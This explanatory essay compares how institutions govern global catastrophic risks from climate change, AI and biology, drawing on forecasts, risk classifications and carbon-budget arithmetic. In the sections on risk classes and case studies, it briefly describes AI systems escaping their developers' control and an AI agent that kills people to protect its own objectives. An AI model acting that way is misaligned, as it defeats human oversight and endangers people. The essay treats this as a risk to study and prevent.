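# Institutions for Global Catastrophic Risk and the Different Demands of Climate, AI and Biology

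## Global catastrophic risks and the bodies that now deal with them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, engineered organisms, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and rare natural events such as asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions. States and companies deal with these dangers through separate treaties, agencies and voluntary rules, created at different times and for different purposes. Climate change comes mainly from lawful everyday activity, whereas writers on AI and biology worry mostly about accidents and misuse. How far institutions should differ as a result is disputed.

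*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold for "serious harm" at the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. By comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times article *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

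Specialists split any such risk into a hazard (the damaging process), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets the hazard do harm) and an exposure (the people or systems within its reach). When a river floods a town, the water is the hazard, the fuse boxes in the cellars are a vulnerability, and everyone who lives on the low ground is the exposure. A town can act on any of the three by damming the river, moving the fuse boxes upstairs, or no longer building near the bank.

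An institution is a lasting set of rules that shapes what people, firms and states do, with or without an organisation to run it. A fire brigade is an institution, and so is the custom of queuing, which no organisation runs. Scholars use the term regime complex for several partly overlapping institutions that deal with one international problem, with none in charge. Free riding means benefiting from protection without helping to provide it. It matters here because a safer climate or a contained epidemic also benefits countries that did nothing to bring it about.

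### The map of 2019

Rhodes and Kemp compiled their map in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, while working at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The 2024 text republishes it, so its judgements date from before Covid-19. They covered eight hazards: AI, asteroid impacts, climate change, nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), unknown risks, and a combined group of pandemics with biological and chemical warfare. For each hazard, they listed the relevant treaties, international organisations, expert networks and company initiatives, and described what these addressed and left out. They also examined inequality and ecological collapse as conditions that make societies more fragile.

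There is plenty of international law on climate change and nuclear weapons, but little enforcement. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 set goals for cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Rhodes and Kemp judged both agreements' compliance mechanisms weak and noted that the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. They also found no procedure for responding to an approaching tipping point, at which part of the climate system shifts abruptly. Nuclear treaties have cut arsenals, but probably not enough to rule out nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that could follow an all-out nuclear war.

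The rules on biology were broad, but few staff supported them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, had a support unit of three people and no system for checking compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention had an organisation with around 500 staff, a yearly budget of about €70 million and regular inspections. National health services were another weak point, because many governments could not contain an outbreak before it crossed a border.

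Rhodes and Kemp found no direct governance of advanced AI under international law. Companies regulated themselves, with academic and civil society groups working alongside them, but this coverage was patchy. In a 2017 survey of 45 projects to build very capable general AI, only 15 were directly involved in safety research.

Governance was not proportionate to the size or frequency of the danger. Super-volcanic eruptions happen perhaps once in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once in several hundred thousand, yet asteroid risk was better governed, with a UN committee, a warning network and a planning group of space agencies. No central body had the power to coordinate responses or look out for new dangers. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction comes closest in name, but it concentrates on smaller natural disasters. It is disputed whether a central body would be an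 improvement.

The table gives the main bodies for the three risks compared here, with their powers as Rhodes and Kemp described them in 2019.

| Risk | Main bodies and treaties | What they may legally do |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and Paris Agreement; Green Climate Fund; Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Member states set common goals and rules, with weak means of compliance. The Fund pays for projects and the Panel assesses the science. No instrument bans fossil fuel extraction. |
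| Biology | Biological Weapons Convention; World Health Organization; UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism | The Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification regime. The World Health Organization oversees disease surveillance and response under the International Health Regulations. The mechanism can investigate alleged use of weapons. |
| AI | International Telecommunication Union; Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; International Organization for Standardization | The Union regulates telecommunications and hosts discussions of AI. Members of the Convention could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, without power to enforce it. The standards body can draft standards. None has a mandate over developers of advanced AI. |

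In late 2026, still no central body deals with global catastrophic risks. Climate law has weakened because President Donald Trump has pulled the United States out of the UN climate convention, as Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world's most severe long-term risk* reports. The finding on AI needs qualifying because the European Union has since passed a binding AI Act, but no worldwide treaty limits who may build advanced AI.

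### How large the risks are

No event in modern history has killed a tenth of humanity, so nobody can estimate these risks from past records as insurers do for house fires. In October 2026, the medical journal *The Lancet* published the most ambitious recent attempt to compare them. Its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of some three dozen members, presented the work at a summit in Berlin. The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. For each threat, it compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one for 2025 to 2100 and took the difference as the expected loss that policy could avert, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

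The commission chose 17 threats from hundreds of candidates. According to Business Today, a threat had to account for at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and policy had to be able to affect it. Smoking, high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition met these conditions, although they kill steadily and would never count as global catastrophes under the 10% definition. Only nuclear conflict and the "malicious use" of AI carried a potential for extinction. The "malicious use" label is misleading because, as quotations in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* show, the commission also applied it to the loss of control over AI systems that adopt harmful goals of their own, with no malicious person involved.

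The commission put the avoidable loss from malicious AI at 10.4 billion DALYs, from nuclear conflict at 9.35 billion and from climate change at 1.89 billion. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość*, a Polish newspaper report, gives 23.1 billion for obesity, although CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes obesity and AI as roughly level. The AI and climate estimates were made too differently to show that AI is five times as dangerous as climate change. The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and counts direct, measurable effects such as heat and air pollution, but largely omits displacement, drought and mental illness. The AI figure is not based on any comparable event, and the commission acknowledged a "wide divergence" among its forecasters.

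Press reports said that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, put the underlying chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%, while experts put it at 12%. Both numbers match those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, and almost certainly come from it. If so, they are four years old. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* notes that the tournament closed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

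The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on extinction risks in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams, where they could see and criticise one another's forecasts, with $1,000 prizes for the most useful comments, according to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*. Later they read another team's written case and revised their answers. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as no more than 5,000 people surviving.

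| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

After months of argument, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was still almost six times the superforecasters'. There are reasons to doubt both estimates. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers professionally, which would push the experts' median up. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody yet knows whether they can forecast as well to the end of the century. The organisers asked about 2024 and 2030 as well as 2100, partly to find out.

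The gap between 2.1% and 12% matters a good deal for a measure such as the commission's. For illustration, if a catastrophe killed 800 million people and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total would be 32 billion DALYs. At a probability of 2.1%, the expected loss would be about 0.7 billion DALYs, below the commission's threshold. At 12%, it would be 3.8 billion, almost four times the threshold. The commission's own model is more elaborate and includes extinction, but any expected loss rises and falls in the same way with the probability used.

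*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, argues that most probabilities people meet in public life come from a tested method, and that forecasts of AI extinction are given the same authority without one. A government that imposes burdens on its citizens owes them reasons, and a forecaster's opinion is not a sufficient reason. The essay concedes that firm evidence of an existential danger may arrive too late to act on, which seems an important concession. Its objection is strong against fine comparisons, such as ranking AI above obesity by DALYs, but much weaker against cheap precautions that would be worth taking whether the risk was 2% or 12%.

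Estimates of catastrophic risk depend as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who makes the forecast. In a study published in June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the panel judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Rhodes and Kemp require 800 times as many deaths. Because the definitions differ, the two sets of odds do not contradict each other, and comparing them cannot show whether the risk has changed over time.

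Researchers can use the historical record to estimate the risk of natural pandemics. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, a health forecasting study, cites an estimate that a pandemic at least as large as Covid-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any given year. If that rate held steady, the chance of at least one more before the end of 2100 would be between 78% and 90%. But Covid-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, so this is the probability of a much smaller event than a global catastrophe. It also excludes engineered organisms, for which no comparable record exists.

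Climate change is different again, because the harm has already begun and the uncertainty is about how far it will go. Rhodes and Kemp cited projections of 2.0°C to 4.9°C of warming by 2100 on the emissions path of the time. Research in physics and economics can narrow that range. Estimating how many people a given amount of warming would kill is much harder, because the toll also depends on harvests, migration and war.

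Opinion about these risks can shift faster than the evidence. For its Global Risk Report 2026, the United Nations asked 1,300 people in government, business, civil society and other fields across 155 countries to assess 28 risks. Respondents rated failure to act on climate change the most important. New pandemics and other biological risks had the largest fall in perceived importance since the first survey in 2024 and dropped out of the top ten in every region, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*. Concern about AI rose sharply. Respondents also rated international institutions least prepared for technological threats. AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

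The survey ran from February to April 2026, and its report states that the rankings measure perceptions. The drop in concern about biology is therefore not evidence that pandemics have become less likely. Six years after Covid-19, people may have turned to other worries, especially large-scale war. The drop can still do harm, because issues that attract less attention often lose funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* reports that 86% of respondents already considered spending on risk reduction and prevention inadequate.

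## Accident, malice and ordinary activity as origins of catastrophe

The British astrophysicist Martin Rees summed up the new dangers of technology as "error" and "terror". An error is a mistake by people who mean no harm, as when researchers alter a virus to understand pandemics and accidentally let it escape. Terror is deliberate mass destruction, as when a cult spreads a disease. In his book *Our Final Century*, Rees warned that the danger may come less from governments than from "individuals or small groups with access to ever more advanced technology". He predicted that thousands or even millions of people might one day be able to make biological weapons, because the work needs the same equipment as ordinary medicine and farming.

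Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, traces this pair through later writing on catastrophic risk and argues that it leaves out economic and political systems. Both words imply a culprit, someone who blunders or someone who attacks. A family that heats its house with coal is using a legal fuel in a stove that works as intended, and means no harm. Yet the carbon dioxide from millions of such stoves helps to warm the planet. The pair also fits poorly with asteroid impacts, which have no culprit, and with wars between states, which involve more than a small group.

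Rees himself considered these things, and his books are broader than the slogan. The American edition of his book has "Environmental Disaster" in the subtitle, next to terror and error. Jones notes that he also wrote at length about nuclear weapons and, later, about economic growth and short-term politics.

### Sorting risks by origin

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) proposed a fuller classification. It was written for extinction risks but also suits smaller catastrophes. It sorts risks by how many people it takes to cause the harm, and by whether those people are unaware of it, aware of it, or trying to bring it about. Natural risks, which need no people, form one class, and the remaining combinations give six more.

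| Class | Who causes it | What they know or want | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Nobody | – | A large asteroid | Research to find the hazard and make it rarer, such as asteroid searches and deflection |
| Unseen | Few people | They are unaware of the harm | A physics experiment with an effect nobody predicted | Careful risk management wherever people try something new; regular searches for unknown dangers |
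| Accident | Few people | They know it could happen and do not want it | A false alarm that starts a nuclear war | Fail-safe design, operating routines, insurance, or giving up the technology |
| Malicious | Few people | They want to do widespread harm | Terrorists with an engineered virus | Action against extremism; limits on access to dangerous information |
| Latent | Many people | They are unaware of the harm | Asbestos before doctors knew its effects | As for unseen risks, with clear channels for warnings to reach decision-makers |
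| Commons | Many people | They know of the harm and carry on | Continued use of fossil fuels | Institutions or customs that make cooperation possible; a political voice for future generations |
| Conflict | Many people | They intend harm, usually as a means to something else | A world war | Cooperation between the parties |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between catastrophes caused by few people and those caused by many at around 100,000 or a million people. They thought most plausible risks lie far from this boundary, on one side or the other. Some could be caused by an individual, a company or a military unit, while others would take the population of a great power or of the whole world. The number of people involved matters because prevention usually works best at the source. Inspectors can visit every laboratory that handles a dangerous virus, but they can't visit every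 car, cement works and cattle farm that emits greenhouse gases, so governments have to change what is legal, cheap or normal for everybody.

Knowledge and intention come in degrees. A risk still counts as unseen if outsiders have raised the alarm but the people doing the work remain largely unaware of it. A group counts as malicious if it wants widespread damage, even if it doesn't want human extinction. Most of those who wage war want something other than damage, such as territory or safety. Conflict risk resembles commons risk in that both sides might do better under a settlement that they fail to reach.

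Insurance and blame are both limited as remedies for accidents. Insurance premiums make a laboratory pay in advance for the accidents it may cause. But no insurer could pay out after the death of a tenth of humanity, so premiums would reflect only smaller accidents. Blame deters carelessness, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives people a reason to conceal danger. A technician who expects to lose her job over a torn glove may not report it, and the laboratory then loses days it could have spent tracing her contacts.

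### Rare motives and common ones

Catastrophes differ in whether they require unusual motives or only those most people have. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines how inventions might devastate civilisation, which he defines as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless states acquire far stronger powers of policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and describes four kinds of vulnerability.

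In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives could cause it. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his biological version, five semi-skilled people need a year to make an agent that could kill billions. Suppose one person in ten million would release such an agent if able to. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000, or about 0.01%. If ten million people have the skill, the chance rises to about 63%, even though nobody has become more hostile.

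In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. This requires widely shared motives, such as money, comfort and convenience. If only one person in a million drove, cars would not warm the planet. Catching a few offenders therefore cannot prevent the harm.

Bostrom illustrated this type with "worse global warming", a hypothetical case in which the same mechanism as real climate change raises temperatures by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He did not claim that actual warming would meet his standard of devastation.

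Type-2a covers powerful actors with a strong incentive to take one destructive step, such as nuclear rivals who would each survive only by striking first. Type-0 covers hidden dangers, where everyone would mistakenly go ahead even with perfect cooperation. American scientists made such a mistake before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

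A hypothetical case shows where the border between these two types lies. Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They might still have tested it because they feared Germany would build one first. The end of the world would then have been an accident, but Bostrom counted this case as Type-2a because rivalry would have made the risk seem worth taking.

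Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, took Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but contrasted it with a "Friendly World", in which inventions of this kind are extremely unlikely to appear. Nobody can yet tell which is right. Nielsen also pointed out that the answer does not depend only on the laws of physics. For example, whether a particular molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of those exposed to it.

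### The pressure behind an accident

In early 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

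Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to show that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risks, which come from the incentives and arrangements that people act within. The terms "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as a more careful engineer or a better-guarded product. One sign that a risk is structural is that replacing the person at that last step would not make the danger much smaller. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

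AI that works as its designers intended can also add to the pressure on people who never misuse it. If software made it easy to find missile submarines, a nuclear state might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and be tempted to fire them first in a crisis.

Structural risk is hard to delimit because almost any harm has some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, notes that the category has vague boundaries and overlaps with accidents and misuse. It is probably most useful as a reason to ask, after identifying an accident, what structural causes contributed to it.

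Negligence is similarly hard to classify. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular was at fault. The Uber case supports both views, because the engineers could have refused to make the choice they made, but another team under the same pressure might have made it too.

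*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists several newer classifications that put structural or systemic risks beside misuse and malfunction. Chin's own method rates each risk on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents, and whether the harm follows a direct path or emerges from feedback within a complex system. Under this method, an AI-assisted biological attack is intentional, human-led and direct. Rating every dimension takes longer than choosing a single label, but it lets a risk be classed as both accidental and structural.

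### Slow catastrophes

Nothing in the classification by origin requires a catastrophe to be sudden. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a text first presented in 2016, objected that research on existential risk concentrated on single events that kill directly. Past civilisations often declined slowly, through many weaknesses acting together, and even a small shock could unsettle a society already in that state. Liu and colleagues expressed the point as a product:

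Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

These quantities have no common units, so the formula cannot produce a number, but it implies that halving a vulnerability does as much good as halving the hazard. A moderate crop disease, for instance, may cause famine in a country that relies on a single crop but only minor trouble in one with varied farming. The formula is less useful for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet, because no society could prepare to survive them.

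They then sorted vulnerabilities by how people bring them about. Some are inherent in being human, such as the need for food. Others come from omission, negligence or intention, terms taken from law. The lack of an asteroid defence is an omission, whereas failure to coordinate over a known danger such as climate change is negligence. Their example of intention is a nuclear state that keeps its missiles ready to fire on warning. Warning systems can fail, but the state accepts some danger of accidental war in order to deter its enemies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a war started by a false alarm as an accident. That is compatible with calling the vulnerability intentional, because the state chooses to keep its missiles ready even though it would be launching them by mistake.

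Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, tried to explain why slow risks receive less attention. She distinguished "sexy" risks, which have an identifiable villain or blunderer, from "unsexy" ones, in which ordinary behaviour gradually damages things everyone shares. Creeping normalcy means that each year's change is small enough to seem normal. In a recorded talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann (2019) added that people tend to play unsexy risks down or describe them as something else.

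Her main example, overpopulation, is contested because birth rates have been falling in most of the world for decades. Climate change fits her description of an unsexy risk well, but it is not obscure, since failure to act on it came first in the UN survey of 2026. For climate, at least, the larger problem is that people know about the harm but do not stop it.

### Six cases

Coal shows how a risk can change class while the activity stays the same. Nineteenth-century mill owners who burned it, like many other people, did not know that it affected the climate, so the risk was latent. The remedy then was research and a way to get the results to those in power. Once scientists had established the effect and people kept burning coal, it became a commons risk, and the remedy became cooperation to burn less. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues noted that fossil fuels could be a latent risk today if the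 climate is more sensitive than expected and continued burning triggers a truly catastrophic shift. Coal can therefore be a commons risk because of the warming people expect and also a latent risk because of a threshold nobody has found.

In summarising the paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Jones gives the burning of fossil fuels before scientists understood the effect as an example of latent risk, and burning them now as an example of commons risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues were less definite. They wrote only that failure to act together on warming "may be" a commons risk, and added that poor understanding of the dynamics blurs the line between this and latent risk. They may have been cautious because their subject was extinction, and it is far from certain that warming could cause it. Jones's firmer wording is reasonable for lesser harms, but it omits the possibility that the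 worst part of the danger is still undiscovered. In that case, research into thresholds would be needed even with an agreement to cut emissions.

A laboratory escape is normally an accident risk. The few people involved know that a dangerous organism could get out, and they can address that danger with fail-safe equipment and strict routines, or by abandoning the experiment. If the researchers do not realise that they have made the organism more dangerous, the risk is unseen, and precautions chosen for the original organism may be too weak.

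A deliberate release of a dangerous organism is classified by who is responsible. A release by a terrorist group is a malicious risk, addressed through police work, action against extremism and limits on dangerous information. If an army used the same organism in a war between nations, it would be a conflict risk. Policing does little against an enemy state, so prevention would depend on agreements between governments.

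The danger of an AI system acting against its developer's intent has moved from an unseen risk to an accident risk for companies that test for it. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed an AI agent that kills people to protect its own objectives as an unseen risk, because nobody knew of a learning method that could produce one. By 2025, Chin could list sudden loss of control among the dangers that leading AI companies typically test for, which means those companies have foreseen it. The system may act deliberately, but the classes refer to people's intentions. The *Lancet* commission labels this danger "malicious use", but screening customers for malicious use would not stop a system that had acquired a harmful goal in training.

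Competing firms that each cut safety work are the hardest case to classify as accident, malice or ordinary activity. Suppose that skipping a test saves a firm $50 million and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $100 billion, of which the firm would bear $2 billion. The firm's expected loss is $20 million, so it gains $30 million by skipping the test, while the expected loss to the world is $1 billion. If every firm faces the same choice, they will all skip the test, even though each understands the danger and none wants the accident.

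A handful of companies employ too few people to count as "many", so this is an accident risk under the classification, but it works like a commons risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it structural, and it resembles Bostrom's Type-2a, in which a few powerful actors are enough to cause a catastrophe. The number of people involved is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a catastrophe requires a failure of cooperation, since even five companies can fail to cooperate. Better engineering at one firm helps little if a less careful competitor takes its customers. Nielsen suggested an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, which would make every firm pay for the harm it imposes on others.

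### How far the contrast holds

Each hazard has more than one pathway to catastrophe, although the usual contrast between everyday emissions and accidents or misuse is broadly right about the main ones. A few people could alter the climate through solar geoengineering. Liu and colleagues warned that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could backfire badly if the programme were interrupted, which would be an accident risk. Pandemics can arise naturally and spread through ordinary air travel.

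Climate and biological risks still differ in how many people contribute to them and how common their motives are. Emissions continue because of motives that billions of people share, whereas a single group with a rare motive could release a pathogen. A government would fail if it tried to cut emissions by finding offenders, or if it relied on general goodwill to prevent the release of a pathogen. AI risk can resemble biological risk when a terrorist uses AI, but the competing firms are few and have quite ordinary motives.

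Even when only a few people create a danger, many have to contribute to preventing it, and each country is tempted to free ride on its neighbours' laboratory security. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observed that a commons problem is likely to be the cause when the world invests too little in prevention, whatever the origin of the risk.

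## How ordinary economies and politics produce climate risk

People release most carbon dioxide by buying energy for ordinary purposes, at a price that leaves out much of the harm. A driver who burns a litre of petrol puts about 2.3 kilograms of it into the air. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 of damage per tonne, that litre does about 44 cents of damage over time. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the sale an externality. Governments can add it to the price through a tax, but many fuels carry little or no charge for their carbon. A family that gives up its car bears all the inconvenience and gets a tiny share of the benefit.

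The damage also comes late. Land and ocean absorb roughly half of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on total emissions to date. Ice sheets and sea levels take even longer to respond.

This delay matters to companies and politicians. A company that wants an 8% annual return treats $1 million of damage in 40 years as worth about $46,000 today, even if it expects to pay the bill itself. At a rate of 2%, the same damage would be worth about $453,000. A minister who raises fuel taxes faces angry drivers at the next election, while many of the people who would gain from a cooler climate can't vote in it because they are children, foreigners or not yet born.

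### A worked carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists, reports in its yearly accounts, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), that 150 billion tonnes remain for a limit of 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, so the budget would last about three and a half years at that rate.

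If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the total would be half the starting rate multiplied by the number of years, so the fall could take at most 2 × 150 ÷ 43.3, or about seven years. After one more year at the present rate, only 106.7 billion tonnes would be left, and the fall would have to take less than five years. Each year of stable emissions therefore shortens the time available for the fall by two years.

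| Warming limit | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Years at 2026 emissions | Years for a straight-line fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1.7°C | 482 | 11 | 22 |
| 2°C | 1,012 | 23 | 47 |

The budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C come from the Global Carbon Project's previous edition, minus projected emissions for 2026. All such budgets are uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and 30 billion for an 83% chance. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes over the past year, but the report's central estimate did not shrink because a reassessment found that human-caused warming had increased less than expected.

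Other revisions shrink the remaining carbon budget. Warming thaws permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, which then releases carbon. A study summarised in *永久冻土融化和野火持续减少剩余碳预算* (2026), a Chinese-language page from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, found that abrupt thaw and wildfires cut the 1.5°C budget by 25% and the 2°C budget by 17%, compared with models that ignore them.

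The carbon budget for 1.5°C will probably run out whatever governments now do, but each further tonne will still add to warming. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculations reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If emissions stayed at 43.3 billion tonnes a year from 2027 to 2050, they would total about 1,040 billion tonnes and add roughly 0.5°C. Human-caused warming reached 1.38°C in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. It has lately been rising by 0.27°C per decade, somewhat faster than carbon dioxide alone would explain, because people also emit other greenhouse gases and have cut sulphur pollution, which cools the planet.

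The accumulated carbon dioxide is also hard to remove. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of it from the air this century and storing it permanently. Reforestation already removes a good deal, but deforestation releases more. Newer methods, such as machines that filter air, remove about 2 million tonnes a year, equivalent to less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. At that rate, they would take more than 140,000 years to remove 320 billion tonnes.

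Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the last decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, but its range runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so they may not fall at all. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes most of the projected fall to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which pushed oil emissions down by 1.9%. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have still pushed total emissions to a record.

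The oil shock worked rather like a sudden tax. People used less oil once it became scarce and expensive, and oil emissions fell in every major region. But no government chose this price rise, and its effect may end when tankers can sail again.

### Carbon lock-in

Energy equipment lasts for decades, and once owners have built it, they consider only the cost of running it. An existing coal power station might cost $35 per megawatt-hour to fuel and maintain, while a new solar farm with batteries would cost $50 and a new coal station $80, including construction. Anyone building a new plant would choose solar, but the owner of the old station would keep burning coal, because closing it would not recover the money spent on building it. Coal emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a government would have to charge more than $15 a tonne to make closure the cheaper choice.

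Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 and applied it both to machines and to the systems built around them. People build roads, pipelines, training courses, safety codes and tax systems to suit each technology. A town with a refinery depends on the refinery's wages and taxes, and people in a suburb without buses need cars. Each of these arrangements is sensible by itself, but together they make a low-carbon alternative harder to use even after its price has fallen.

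Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2019 that the world's existing power stations, factories, buildings and vehicles would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if people used them for as long as they had in the past. The estimate ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how hard owners run their equipment. The central figure is more than four times the present carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C, though some of these emissions have occurred since the estimate was made. Owners could close equipment early to avoid some of the rest, but someone would have to bear the financial loss.

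Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, and about half of the avoided emissions are in China. The remaining third still adds to total emissions, which need to fall. For a sustained decline, clean energy has to grow faster than demand and replace existing equipment that still works.

### The rules of ordinary commerce

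Jones argues that some economic rules hinder the move away from fossil fuels, starting with those that protect foreign investors. Under many treaties, a foreign company can take a government before an arbitration panel if it believes a new policy has unlawfully damaged its investment. Companies have used this process to challenge emission limits, carbon taxes and refusals of drilling permits. In 2021, the German energy company RWE claimed €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a law to end coal power by 2030, though it later dropped the case. Jones points out that poorer countries have less money to defend themselves, so they may abandon or delay a policy just because a company threatens a claim.

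Investor protection has a legitimate purpose, since it also protects wind farm investors when a government breaks its promises. But it lasts long enough to cause problems for climate policy. The European Union left the Energy Charter Treaty, which RWE had relied on, in 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

Public debt is her second case. By 2018, developing countries were spending on average more than a tenth of their government revenue on debt repayments, and some spent up to 70%. When a storm destroys roads and harvests, an indebted country often has to borrow again to rebuild, which leaves less for protection against the next one. High interest rates also favour fossil fuels, because nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start. A $1 million loan over 25 years costs about $64,000 a year at 4% interest and $127,500 at 12%. A sunny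 country that borrows at 12% may keep burning coal for purely financial reasons. Jones mentions debt relief and exchanges of debt for climate spending as possible remedies.

Her third case concerns patents and other intellectual property. She cites evidence that these rights have reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, and notes that the countries most responsible for past emissions stand to profit from selling the remedy. Some campaigners want a waiver like the one proposed for Covid-19 vaccines. Intellectual property seems the weakest of her three cases today, because solar panels have become very cheap and, for many poor countries, borrowing costs are probably a larger obstacle than licence fees.

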